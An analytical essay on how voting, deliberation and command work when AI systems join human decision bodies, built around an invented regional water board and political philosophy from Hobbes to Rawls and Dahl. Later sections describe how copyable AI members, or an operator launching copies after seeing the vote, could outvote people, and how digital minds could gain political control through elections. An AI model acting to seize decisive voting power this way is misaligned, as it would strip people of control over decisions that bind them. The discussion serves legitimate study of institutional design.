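# Collective decisions among participants of very different speed and ability

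## Voting, deliberation and command, and how AI participants differ from people

A group that has to act as one needs a decision procedure, which is a rule for turning many opinions into a single decision that binds every member. Parliaments, juries, company boards, armies and housing cooperatives all have one, and most combine voting, argument among members, and orders that some people give and others carry out. These rules grew out of long experience with people, who read at similar speeds, sleep at night and can be in only one place at a time.

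Since 2025 a few governments and companies have given AI systems a place in their decision procedures, mostly as advisers or as workers under instruction, and in at least one case as a company director with a vote. A mixed body is a group of people and AI systems that makes decisions together. Anyone who designs one, or judges whether one is fair and works well, needs to know which inherited rules depend on the participants being alike, and how badly those rules fail when the participants differ.

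### Counting votes, exchanging reasons, giving orders

In a vote, participants decide by counting votes, under rules that set who can vote, how much each vote counts and how many votes a proposal needs to pass. Deliberation is the exchange of reasons, usually before a vote and occasionally instead of one. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) summarises the tradition of deliberative democracy as holding that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from this exchange. Under command, one person decides, tells others what to do and checks that they have done it.

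Institutions combine voting, deliberation and command. Members of a parliament debate, amend and vote on a bill, and ministers then direct the civil service that carries out the law. Jurors hear the same evidence and deliberate in private, and in many courts they must all agree, so one dissenter can prolong the discussion for days. A firm runs mostly on command, although its board votes.

*Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a paper on deliberative polling, contrasts a crowd, which has only volume, with an assembly, which has a procedure for turning volume into a decision. The paper argues that people who disagree about everything else can accept the procedure because it constrains the form of the decision but not its content. That acceptance matters a good deal to the losing side, and a body that includes both people and AIs would also have to earn it.

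Voting, deliberation and command have different limits. A vote takes little time, but its result is informative only if the voters do not all make the same mistakes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the classic demonstration, in which Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox and the median fell within 1% of the truth. Accuracy usually rises with group size and then levels off, and extra members help only if they gather their information at least partly independently. Deliberation takes hours. *Rules Before Oracles* treats hours of public thinking, rather than the number of voters, as the binding constraint on democracy, and notes that Athenian citizens had time to deliberate because slaves did the work. Command takes up the attention of the superior, whose review capacity is the number of decisions he or she can check in a given time.

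### The likeness these procedures suppose

This section tests the claim that voting, deliberation and command all assume members of similar ability who work on similar time scales. The philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) state it directly in *Artificial Persons*, where they argue that existing moral and political theories fit beings who are mortal, embodied, vulnerable and "roughly equal in capacities". They quote John Rawls, whose theory of justice starts from people "roughly similar in physical and mental powers", none of whom can dominate the rest. They add that "one person, one vote" presupposes persons who are separate and easy to count, and that there is no obvious way to count an AI system that can split into duplicates and merge them again.

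Howells-Whitaker and Lazar write about future systems that would qualify as persons, and they do not think today's systems do. But the practical half of their argument does not depend on the systems being persons. A deadline or a majority rule can fail because one participant is very fast or very numerous, whatever its moral standing.

Human groups have never been equal. Juries include both engineers and people who left school at fifteen, and firms have hierarchies partly because ability and information differ. Groups that include AI therefore differ from human groups in degree. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe human capabilities as diverging within a fairly restricted range, and the useful question is how far outside that range a given procedure still works. There is a large literature about ability but much less about time. Human members all think at about the same speed, so few constitutions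 need to mention it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that larger groups often take longer to decide, and lists the timing of collective decisions as a frontier for research.

### How AI participants differ, with figures from 2026

**Speed.** *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Its estimate for reading aloud, a fair stand-in for speech in a meeting, is 183. *GPT-6 Astra*, Artificial Analysis' test report on a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced, records an output of 45 to 49 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word in English, so the model writes a little over 2,000 words a minute, including reasoning that precedes the answer. That is eleven or twelve times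 the rate for reading aloud.

The gap in response time is much wider. Response time is the calendar time a participant needs to read a proposal and answer it, and a person's includes meals, sleep and other work. GPT-6 Astra took between 3.1 and 19.2 minutes for an average benchmark task, depending on how much effort the user requested, and the two fastest models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* took 0.6 and 1.2 minutes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price, so two participants with the same model may respond at different speeds because one has more money.

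GPT-6 Astra can take in a million tokens in a single request, which Artificial Analysis equates to about 1,500 A4 pages. A person reading at Brysbaert's rate would need about 52 hours, well over a working week, to read that much before forming a view. The largest context window in Artificial Analysis's comparison holds ten times as much. However, a model may not make good use of every page it takes in.

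**Copying and merging.** A copy is another running instance of the same AI system. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents, all running one model, that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier effort with dozens of agents and a human researcher had taken 11 days, but the later team started with 47 lemmas that the earlier one had proved, so the two times are not directly comparable. The larger team does show how easily numbers can grow, since nobody had to recruit or train each additional agent. The agents merged their results through a shared database and a common store of code. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also consider a more extreme kind of merging, in which several minds fuse into one.

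The earlier effort used roughly 6 billion tokens and the later one about 2 billion. A person reading day and night at 238 words a minute would take about twelve years to finish 2 billion tokens.

**Shared errors.** Copies of an AI model have the same training and so much the same blind spots. Asking ten of them is closer to asking one person ten times than to asking ten people. Assigning them different roles may not fix this. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* cites a 2024 finding by Taubenfeld and colleagues that agents assigned different political positions drift back towards the model's own leanings as a debate goes on.

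An AI system can be excellent at one task and mediocre at the next. In the results accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scores 89.3% on a test of operating a computer and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. The tests use different scales, so the scores can't be compared exactly, but a voter who has seen the system do well on one kind of problem has little reason to trust it on another. People's abilities are uneven too, but colleagues have a lifetime of practice at guessing the limits of what another person knows.

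### Adviser, delegate, subordinate, member

What these differences do to a group depends on the role that the AI system has in it.

An adviser informs the people who decide but has no vote. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* also describes it as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards. In September 2026 the cabinet added a Cabinet AI Advisor. It analyses the policies and legislation that come before ministers, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The technology site tbreak reports that it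 consists of 32 specialised advisers that follow up with ministers 24 hours a day.

A delegate votes or negotiates on behalf of someone who can withdraw the mandate. AI delegates in public decision-making are still largely a proposal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents that know their users' preferences could attend local government proceedings that the users have no time for. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) imagines AI representatives that negotiate for the public in real time, arguing that AI systems in business will probably act much faster than human regulators can respond. It concedes that representatives that only extrapolate from past preferences lack accountability.

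A subordinate carries out orders, and this is by far the most common role. The Fermat team worked purely by command. Martin and colleagues appointed one agent as lead and 999 as helpers, told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. An automatic classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. AI systems therefore gave the helpers their orders and made the first check on their actions. Governments are moving in the same direction. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, from Middle East AI News, reports that the UAE aims to use agentic AI (systems that pursue a task through many steps on their own) in half of its government sectors and operations within two years.

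An AI system can be a member with its own vote. The clearest example is SKAI, which sits on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presents it as an independent director with voting rights that analyses material including the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI alongside seven people and dates its membership from 26 September 2025. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* records that SKAI has since taken part in a meeting he chaired. The news agency Fergana asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt. When all eight directors vote, SKAI can at most turn a four-to-three majority among the people into a tie. Its appointment shows that a state-owned body is willing to give an AI system a formal vote, but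 provides little evidence about how such a vote works under pressure.

### The water board

An invented example, a regional water board with nine human members, makes the later arguments easier to compare. The members decide when to release water from the reservoirs, when to restrict its use and which mains to replace first. They argue over proposals, vote on them by simple majority and give orders to the staff who run the sluices and pumps, so the board uses deliberation, voting and command. An AI system then joins the board in one of the four roles, depending on the argument.

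| | Each of the nine people | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 60% | 90% |
| Response time | one day | one minute |
| Running copies | one | up to ten |

Competence here is the probability that a participant picks the better of two options when one is in fact better. If the nine people make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least five of them are right is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), summed from k = 5 to k = 9, which comes to about 0.73.

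Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from nine. Voting raises the people's accuracy from 60% individually to 73% as a board. The AI system alone is more accurate than the board, at 90%.

Now suppose each of the ten copies gets a vote, so that together they hold ten of the nineteen votes. If they share all their errors, they vote as a block and decide every outcome. The board is then right 90% of the time, and the votes of its nine human members have no effect.

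The participants are just as unequal in speed. In the day that a person takes to answer one proposal, a single AI copy taking a minute per answer can answer 1,440. A minute is at the quick end of current measurements, but even at GPT-6 Astra's slowest setting, which takes 19.2 minutes a task, a copy could answer 75.

The competence figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and a flat 90% is too generous for any system whose ability is as uneven as the benchmarks suggest. The figures also apply only to questions where one answer is better than the other, such as whether a pumping station will fail this winter. Neither answer may be better when the question is whether the farmers or the city should go short of water in a drought, and no board member, human or AI, has a competence of 90% on that question.

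## Whether equal votes depend on roughly equal minds

Suppose one of the nine people on the water board is a retired hydrologist who understands reservoirs far better than the others. She still has one vote, and few people would find that odd. If an AI system that is right 90% of the time joins people who are right 60% of the time, giving everyone one vote needs more justification. Whether it can be justified depends on why the people had equal votes before the AI joined.

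### What the theorems assume about voters

The mathematics of voting might implicitly assume that voters are alike. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Decisiveness means every set of ballots produces a result, which may be a tie. Anonymity means the result stays the same when voters exchange ballots. Neutrality means that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. Positive responsiveness means that if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

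To prove this, suppose *a* members vote to release water from the reservoir, *b* vote against, and the rest abstain. By anonymity, it doesn't matter who cast which ballot, so the result depends only on *a* and *b*. When *a* = *b*, reversing every ballot leaves the totals, and therefore the result, unchanged. But neutrality requires that reversing every ballot also reverse the result, so the result must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for release breaks the tie in its favor, and further votes keep release ahead. Release therefore wins exactly when *a* > *b*.

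Anonymity, the condition that makes votes equal, requires that the result stay the same when two voters exchange ballots. Suppose the AI system joins the nine people with three votes. Five people want to release the water, while four people and the AI system do not, so release loses by five votes to seven. If the AI system exchanges ballots with one of the five, release wins by seven votes to five, even though there are still five ballots on each side. May's theorem rules out such a board for anyone who wants anonymity, but it gives no reason to want anonymity. The ballots could come from engineers, children or coin tosses, because the proof assumes nothing about the voters' ability.

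In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when voters rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings can meet all four of the following conditions. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings and return a consistent collective one. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. The collective order of two options must depend only on how voters rank those two. No voter can be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

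The board can face Arrow's problem even without an AI system. Suppose three members rank the options, from best to worst, as release, restrictions, waiting; three rank them as restrictions, waiting, release; and three rank them as waiting, release, restrictions. Release then beats restrictions, restrictions beat waiting, and waiting beats release, each by six votes to three. Majority voting therefore gives no consistent order, however clever the voters are.

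Arrow's conditions require much less equality than May's. A board that gave the AI system three votes would still have no dictator. A block of ten copies would not violate Arrow's ban on dictators either, because the ban concerns single voters and no copy prevails alone. Arrow does assume that voters can rank the options consistently, but each can do so without being like the others. Both theorems therefore hold for a mixed body, and neither can show that its votes ought to be equal.

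### Equality as a truce

One old justification starts from the danger people pose to each other. Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) describes people as so nearly equal by nature that nobody can claim a benefit that others may not claim as well. Even the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by plotting or with allies. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mental ability, because prudence is only experience, and people gain equal experience in equal time if they apply themselves equally to the same things.

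That reason fails for participants who gain experience at very different speeds. If the board's AI system keeps a record of what it learns, by the end of its first week it has as much experience as a person gains in a long career.

Hobbes gave a second argument for equality in *Of the other Lawes of Nature*, a chapter of his earlier book *De Cive*. He argued that even if people are unequal, peace requires them to treat each other as equals. His reasons were that hardly anyone is so dull as to prefer another's rule to his own, and that the wiser and stronger do not often win when they fight the rest.

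Neither premise can be relied on in a mixed body. Developers might train an AI system not to want to govern itself, and it would then make no trouble if the board refused it a vote. A system that could reliably win the fight would gain little from a truce. Hobbes also held, in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, that a covenant of mutual trust is invalid while either side fears that the other will not keep it. People can still offer AI systems terms and enforce them, because people own the computers. If that changed, people would have to rely on promises they could not enforce.

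In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume argues that justice arises solely from its usefulness to the public, and he tests the claim by imagining conditions in which justice would be useless. One is a world so abundant that nobody needs property. In another, people live among rational creatures so much weaker in body and mind that they cannot resist or make anyone feel their resentment. Hume concludes, as Hobbes's argument would suggest, that justice would not restrain how people treat these creatures, though humanity would oblige people to treat them gently. As Baier's *Hume on Resentment* explains, he refuses to call such a relation society, because society requires a degree of equality.

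In Hume's case, a creature's claim to justice depends on its power to resist, regardless of its intelligence. Today's AI systems look more like the helpless creatures than the masters, whatever their test scores, but on Hume's account people would lose their own claim if they became unable to resist AI systems. Hume also saw how readily the strong misjudge whether others are this powerless. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas had tempted them to see those peoples this way, and that they had abandoned the restraints of both justice and humanity.

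The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the argument most carefully in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He listed approximate equality among the plain facts that explain why every human society has rules against violence. People differ in strength and intellect, but nobody is powerful enough to subdue the others for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. Hart added that if some people had been immensely stronger and better able to do without rest, they might have had much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. He said this already happens between states, which are vastly unequal, and that the law between them has a different character as a result.

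An AI system does not sleep and can act in several places at once. Hart's example of states is also a reason not to expect sudden collapse. Small countries have rights against large ones, and large countries often respect them, but enforcement is weak when it is most needed.

Rawls's theory starts from rough equality, which he counted among the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. The others include shared territory, vulnerability to the united force of others, and moderate scarcity, meaning there is enough to make cooperation worthwhile but too little for everyone to have all they want. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar apply each of these conditions to future artificial persons. Such persons could live on computing power and energy instead of food and shelter. They would still use resources that people want, but perhaps without depending on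 people. They might be perfectly able to cooperate on fair terms but have no need to, like the gods, who Aristotle said do not need to live in the city.

None of these accounts justifies equal votes between people and far more powerful AI systems, so they offer the weaker side no protection when it most needs it. They don't fully justify equal votes even among people. Hobbes preferred monarchy, and mutual danger is a reason for everyone to accept common rules, but not for everyone to have a share in making them. AI can also make people less equal in power. If one of nine board members commands ten copies of an AI system and the others command none, the nine are no longer equally able to resist one another.

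### Dahl's case against guardians

The American political scientist Robert Dahl based his defense of equal votes largely on people's interests and competence rather than on who could win a fight. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he starts from the principle that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. A wise ruler could also accept that principle, so Dahl adds the presumption that each adult is the best judge of his or her own interests unless there is a compelling case to the contrary. He concludes that the adult members of an association are well enough qualified, on the whole, to take part in its binding decisions, and that none are so clearly better qualified that the rest should let them decide alone.

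Dahl argues mainly against guardianship, the rule of a minority with superior knowledge and virtue, which Plato recommended. Its defenders often compare the ruler to a doctor. Dahl answers that patients keep the right to stop following a doctor's advice, while a guardian's subjects have given up the right to make the final decision. He also argues that governing takes moral judgement as well as technical skill. Experts on nuclear weapons know more about missiles than other people do, but they have no special knowledge of how many deaths it is acceptable to risk. Even a guardian with both moral and technical knowledge would need to be trustworthy, and to stay so after gaining power.

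Dahl assumes that participants are alike when he claims that nobody is clearly better qualified. This is a reasonable generalisation about people, but it is false of the board's AI system on questions of fact. If the board has to decide whether a pumping station will fail this winter, Dahl's argument gives the human members little reason to overrule the system.

A drought is different because the AI system can forecast what the farmers and the city will each lose but cannot settle whose loss matters more. It might also predict, perhaps better than the farmers can, which decision they will regret in ten years. That would weaken the presumption that they judge their own interests best. But even a correct prediction would not give the system authority to act over their objections, just as it would not give a doctor that authority.

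Trustworthiness is harder to establish in AI systems than in people. Voters can compare a human would-be guardian with other people they have known, but an AI system that performs well in every test may behave differently once nobody can remove it. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues consider the same danger among people whose abilities have been enhanced by drugs or genetic changes. They argue that such enhancement could improve democracy by strengthening civic virtues, the qualities people need to be good citizens. They also take seriously the worry that unequal access would create an elite that uses its great political skill for its own benefit.

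History supports Dahl's suspicion of anyone who offers to sort voters by ability. *Human Enhancements and Voting* (Blodgett-Ford, 2021) recounts how southern American states used literacy tests, poll taxes and residency requirements to keep black citizens from voting for about a century after the Fifteenth Amendment. Some states exempted anyone whose ancestors could vote before 1867, which shows that the tests had little to do with reading. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the tests. This record is strong evidence that people in power misuse such tests, but weaker evidence that an honest test is impossible. It also does not show that a large difference in ability would be irrelevant if someone could measure it fairly.

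Dahl's argument therefore fails on technical questions, but it still applies to conflicts of interest and still justifies giving humans the power to dismiss the expert. It offers little support for giving AI systems votes, because it assumes that voters have interests that deserve equal consideration, and nobody has yet shown that an AI system has such interests.

### Wikler's enhanced majority

Like almost every democrat, Dahl excluded children and people with severe mental disabilities from his presumption. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler asked in 2009 what would follow if ordinary adults came to be in the same position as these groups. His argument is about humans with enhanced intelligence, but it does not depend on how the superior minds came about.

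Bostrom and Savulescu summarize the argument of Wikler's chapter in *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2009), their introduction to the book in which it appeared. Egalitarians believe that all competent people should have the same civic status, even though their mental capacities differ. But societies restrict people they judge incompetent, who may lose the right to vote, to make certain financial decisions or even to move about freely. If enhancement produced a large population whose mental capacities were as far above the average person's today as the average person's are above those of someone now judged incompetent, the reasoning that justifies today's restrictions would seem to let the enhanced restrict everyone else.

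Wikler argues that competence is a threshold whose height depends on how society works. He is answering the natural objection that an adult who can manage a bank account and understand a ballot paper has enough ability, however clever the neighbours become. In passages that the economist Robin Hanson reproduces in *Future Incompetence*, Wikler describes people with mild intellectual disabilities who manage well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. An enhanced majority would do the same, with contracts, machines and public debates that ordinary people could not follow, and would then have humane reasons for taking charge of those people. Wikler writes that it would be within its rights to do so ("In a word: yes"), although Bostrom and Savulescu describe his overall answer as tentative and limited to certain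 circumstances.

The water board could reproduce the move from farm to city in a single meeting by agreeing to receive 1,500 pages of analysis before each decision and to answer within an hour. All nine people would then be incompetent board members. An observer who compared their answers with the AI system's would find good, accurate evidence that the nine should not vote, but the schedule would have produced that evidence.

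The philosopher Gentzel answers Wikler from within classical liberalism. He argues that it lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability. The two cases look alike only if the size of the gap in ability justifies paternalism. If a person's inability to direct their own life justifies it instead, normal adults keep their liberties no matter how much more able the enhanced become.

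This reply works against an argument that relies on the gap alone. It is not enough to answer the examples of the farm and the city, because people can lose the ability to direct their lives when their surroundings change. A common standard in medical ethics makes the problem worse, since it requires patients to understand more when a decision is riskier. A society of superior minds might make many ordinary decisions riskier, so normal adults could fall below the standard even though their abilities hadn't changed.

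The disagreement is over whether people have a claim to surroundings they can manage. Wikler denies that anyone has a right to self-determination strong enough to rule out every arrangement that puts the less talented at a disadvantage. If he is right, Gentzel's protection depends on the goodwill of whoever designs the surroundings. But Wikler's view is compatible with a more modest claim, that those who raise the demands for their own convenience should try lowering them before they take away anyone's vote. This is more practical for a water board, which can change its timetable at the next meeting, than for a city, which cannot easily return to the pace of a farm.

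Hanson argued that paternalists who think a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives should be willing to live under future minds superior to their own. Many people will refuse, but their refusal proves less than it seems to. Wikler himself wondered whether we would object only because we would be the ones ruled. Someone who rejects rule by people with enhanced minds has reason to reconsider how society treats people with intellectual disabilities, many of whom might vote and manage money well if others simplified the procedures.

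### Equal above a threshold

If competence shifts with circumstances, equality needs a different basis. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama believes that liberal democracy depends on an essence shared by all humans, which he calls factor X. This would settle who should have a vote, since AI systems would lack factor X and people would keep it however far they fell behind. But Fukuyama doesn't define factor X, so nobody can say why it should give anyone a right to vote.

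Rawls proposed something more exact, the range property. For example, a point on a plane lies inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin if x² + y² < 1. Whether a point is inside depends on its distance from the centre, but all the points inside have that property equally. The origin is no more inside than the point (0.9, 0.3), which is near the edge, with a sum of 0.9.

Rawls treated moral personality in the same way. It consists of two powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Anyone who has both to the minimum degree needed to cooperate fully in society counts as an equal citizen, and having them to a greater degree does not raise a person's standing. On this view the hydrologist has one vote because she is a citizen, whatever she knows about reservoirs, and a superhuman colleague would not change her standing or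 anyone else's.

A threshold for equal status needs a justification for ignoring differences above it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a threshold is principled only if crossing it marks a change in whatever justifies the status. They maintain that Rawls's threshold meets this test because a being that falls below it cannot play the part of a citizen in a cooperative society. Rawls rejected giving weight to people in proportion to their moral powers because that would be compatible with a caste system.

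The philosopher Allen Buchanan holds that personhood is the highest threshold of moral status, so an enhanced person would be more capable without having a higher status. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, disagrees. He argues that beings below a threshold cannot adequately describe what lies above it. A dog has no idea what a promise is, and humans might be equally unable to describe the qualities of a "post-person". He infers from the statuses already known that higher ones probably exist, and concludes that people should avoid actions that risk creating beings who have them. The inference is speculative, and an impostor would also claim a superior status that nobody on the lower level can examine. But Agar's argument does show that the existence of one threshold does not by itself rule out a higher one.

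People could lose their equal place even if Buchanan is right about status. Gray, in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (2020), warns that radically enhanced people might push others out of cooperation in civil society or treat them paternalistically. Rawls's account is vulnerable here because, although its range property keeps people equal when others merely have greater ability, it defines the minimum by what full cooperation requires. If society comes to run at a speed and complexity that only AI systems can handle, people may no longer meet that minimum, and Wikler's problem returns.

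The political philosopher Ian Carter argued in 2011 that we should not measure people above the threshold at all, because respect requires treating them as opaque and attending "only to their outward features as agents". Howells-Whitaker and Lazar illustrate this with an imagined test of readers' sense of justice to find out whether they are fit to vote. The test would be insulting even though nearly everyone would pass.

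Opacity still permits some examinations of ability. The water board can ask its engineers for qualifications because people apply for jobs, whereas nobody should have to apply to be an equal citizen. The principle also keeps the threshold, so someone must decide who is above it before respect rules out looking further. Adult human beings are generally presumed to be above it. AI systems start without that presumption, and their developers constantly measure their abilities.

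A mixed body would also make opacity harder to maintain, because an AI member that has read every paper its colleagues wrote and every vote they cast could estimate how good each of them is at the job without testing them. Carter's argument gives the board a reason to forbid using such estimates to decide whose vote counts. Among people, his account therefore holds even when far superior minds are present, provided those minds follow the rule too.

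### Equal standing without identical rules

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept Rawls's threshold and apply it to machines. They argue that neither moral power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A future AI system could therefore have both powers and count as a person without feeling anything.

They compare four responses to that possibility and tentatively favour the fourth. Liberals could add sentience to the requirements for personhood, abandon Rawls's conception of the person, extend existing rights to artificial persons with minor changes, or accept them as persons and reconsider what persons owe each other. On that last view, an artificial person would be a source of valid claims in its own right, as a human being is, but its claims would differ because its life would be so different.

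Rawls derives his principles from the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing which place in it they will have. They therefore have to imagine what it is like to occupy each place. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that people could do this for an artificial person, which might have no inner life. A system trained on an enormous quantity of human writing could probably reason about the human position much better than people could reason about its position. Negotiations over fair terms would then be lopsided even if both sides were sincere.

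They draw on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that principles which depend on facts rest on deeper principles which do not. When the facts change, a rule may stop working while the conviction behind it still holds and supports a different rule. They suspect that this will happen to current principles of justice, but they offer no replacements. They leave open whether people and artificial persons would share one constitution or live as two peoples under something like international law, and whether a member of one group could choose to join the other.

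Cohen's distinction suggests an answer to the objection that, if equal standing does not guarantee an artificial person the same vote as a human being, it may not guarantee people equal votes among themselves. Equal votes for people follow from equal standing together with some facts about them: each has one life to lose, each has to live with the decision, and no one has found a way of ranking them that the powerful would not abuse. Those facts remain true of the nine people on the water board after an AI system joins, so the case for equal votes among the nine still holds. Giving the AI system a vote needs a separate case based on facts about AI systems, including whether there is one copy of it or ten.

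## Deciding who is a member and counting those who can be copied

Before the water board can count votes, it has to decide who its members are. If they are all people, this also settles how many members there are, because each person is one member. But an AI system can run as ten copies at once, so the board also has to decide how many members those copies count as.

### Those affected and those bound

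Political theorists have two main answers to who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone it binds. Suppose the water board holds water back in a reservoir, and a fishing village outside its territory loses its catch. The board's decisions don't bind the villagers, so they have a say under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected principle. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle includes everyone, everywhere, in every decision, because a body could always decide something that affects people far away.

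AI systems easily meet both conditions. If an interest is a goal that something is organised to pursue, an AI system has interests, and the board affects them when it cuts off a data centre's cooling water. By that standard, viruses have interests too. The board's rules could also bind an AI system if the law made it a legal person, as it has done for companies and for rivers in India and New Zealand. Membership would then depend on what legislators and judges found convenient.

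Theorists who have applied both principles to AI conclude that each is incomplete, because it describes a relation between a decision and somebody without specifying what sort of being that somebody must be. Two further conditions, patiency and agency, specify this. Patiency means having interests that count for their own sake. Agency means being able to take part, which includes understanding rules, following them and, on the strictest view, judging whether the body that makes them has legitimate authority. A baby has patiency but not agency, so the board must consider babies' interests but does not give them a vote. A machine that reasoned well about justice but had no interests of its own would meet only the agency condition.

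Much then depends on what makes an interest count. If it is consciousness, babies and many animals have patiency, and AI systems lack it until somebody shows that they are conscious. If it is the ability to form and pursue a plan of life, a future AI system might have patiency without feeling anything. Critics object that babies' interests would then not count. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Rawls's reply that the minimum requirement is a capacity, which a child has even before developing it. They add the condition that the moral powers belong to someone over a complete life, so a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes could conceivably be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

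The water board's AI system can follow rules and argue about them, which is at least part of agency. No one has shown that it has interests, so the board does not owe it a vote, but might give it one because it forecasts floods well. SKAI's seat on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund is easiest to understand as a grant of this kind, which the fund could presumably withdraw without wronging anyone.

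### The dispute over AI members

Legislators have begun to act before philosophers agree. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. They also cite the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories hold that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and should not be designed to deserve it. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not bear responsibility for consequences.

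The Pope's point about responsibility is stronger for a board than for an electorate. A board member who votes for a disastrous release of water can lose their seat, lose their reputation or be held liable in court, while a copy that its operator deletes the next morning has nothing comparable to lose. But citizens who vote by secret ballot in a general election don't have to answer for their choice either, and few people think this disqualifies them.

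Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue against this that people have long excluded others by denying that they possess some capacity, and that a being with both moral powers has valid claims, however inconvenient. A law that rules out such claims regardless of the evidence would, they argue, wrong that being. They do agree with the declaration that people have a real choice about whether to create such beings, and should make it before the beings exist.

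The most serious argument against giving AIs the vote is that they could vastly outnumber humans, and it holds even if every digital mind deserves a vote. Digital minds could reproduce as fast as their owners could buy hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that ordinary democratic principles would entitle an enormous majority of them to political control, including control over welfare payments and property. Humans could then lose everything they own through a series of fair elections.

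### Ten copies against nine people

If each copy and each person has one vote, the water board's ten copies can outvote its nine people, but the operator will rarely need all ten. When the people split five to four, two copies that side with the four win by six votes to five. When the people split seven to two, six copies that side with the two are enough. The operator needs all ten only when all nine people vote against it. It could even wait until the people had shown their opinions, start as many copies as it needed to win, and merge them after the meeting.

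The board might answer that ten copies are one member. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, but for practical purposes the board could treat the copies as it would treat a person who had registered under ten names. Computer scientists have long studied that problem, because anyone with several email addresses can vote several times in an online poll.

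### What a rule can do if it cannot check identities

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer looked for voting rules that would be safe even if nobody checked who was voting. He required that no voter ever do better by staying at home (participation) or by casting additional votes (false-name-proofness). He also required neutrality, the condition from May's theorem that a rule must treat the options alike, and he allowed rules to use chance.

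A short argument shows that few possibilities remain when there are two options. Let P(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the board releases the water when *a* ballots favour release and *b* oppose it, where *a* and *b* are both at least 1.

- By participation, another supporter of release must not lose by voting, so P(*a* + 1, *b*) ≥ P(*a*, *b*).
- By false-name-proofness, an existing supporter must not gain by casting that same extra ballot, so P(*a* + 1, *b*) ≤ P(*a*, *b*).

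The extra ballot therefore changes nothing. The same holds for extra ballots on the other side, so every divided vote has the same result as a vote of one against one, which neutrality makes a fair coin toss. The rule can therefore respond only to unanimity. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) shows how weak this makes it with an example in which a hundred votes for release and one against give release a 50% chance.

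More options make matters worse. Conitzer proved that only one kind of rule meets his conditions. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random, regardless of the ballots. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or decides by coin toss if the voters disagree. Suppose all nine people on the board rank release ahead of restrictions and waiting. The draw leaves release out one time in three, so release wins at most two times in three even though everyone ranks it first.

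A cheat in Conitzer's model may cast extra ballots that differ from one another. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, considered only extra ballots identical to the voter's own, the simplest case of copying. They proved that no deterministic rule can resist even these while also satisfying participation and neutrality. Ties partly explain this result, since a deterministic rule must favour one voter or one option when the vote is one against one. More surprisingly, participation and resistance to copies together imply anonymity. If adding an identical ballot never changes the result, then adding a stranger's copy of a member's ballot and removing the original leaves the result the same, so it cannot matter whose ballot it was.

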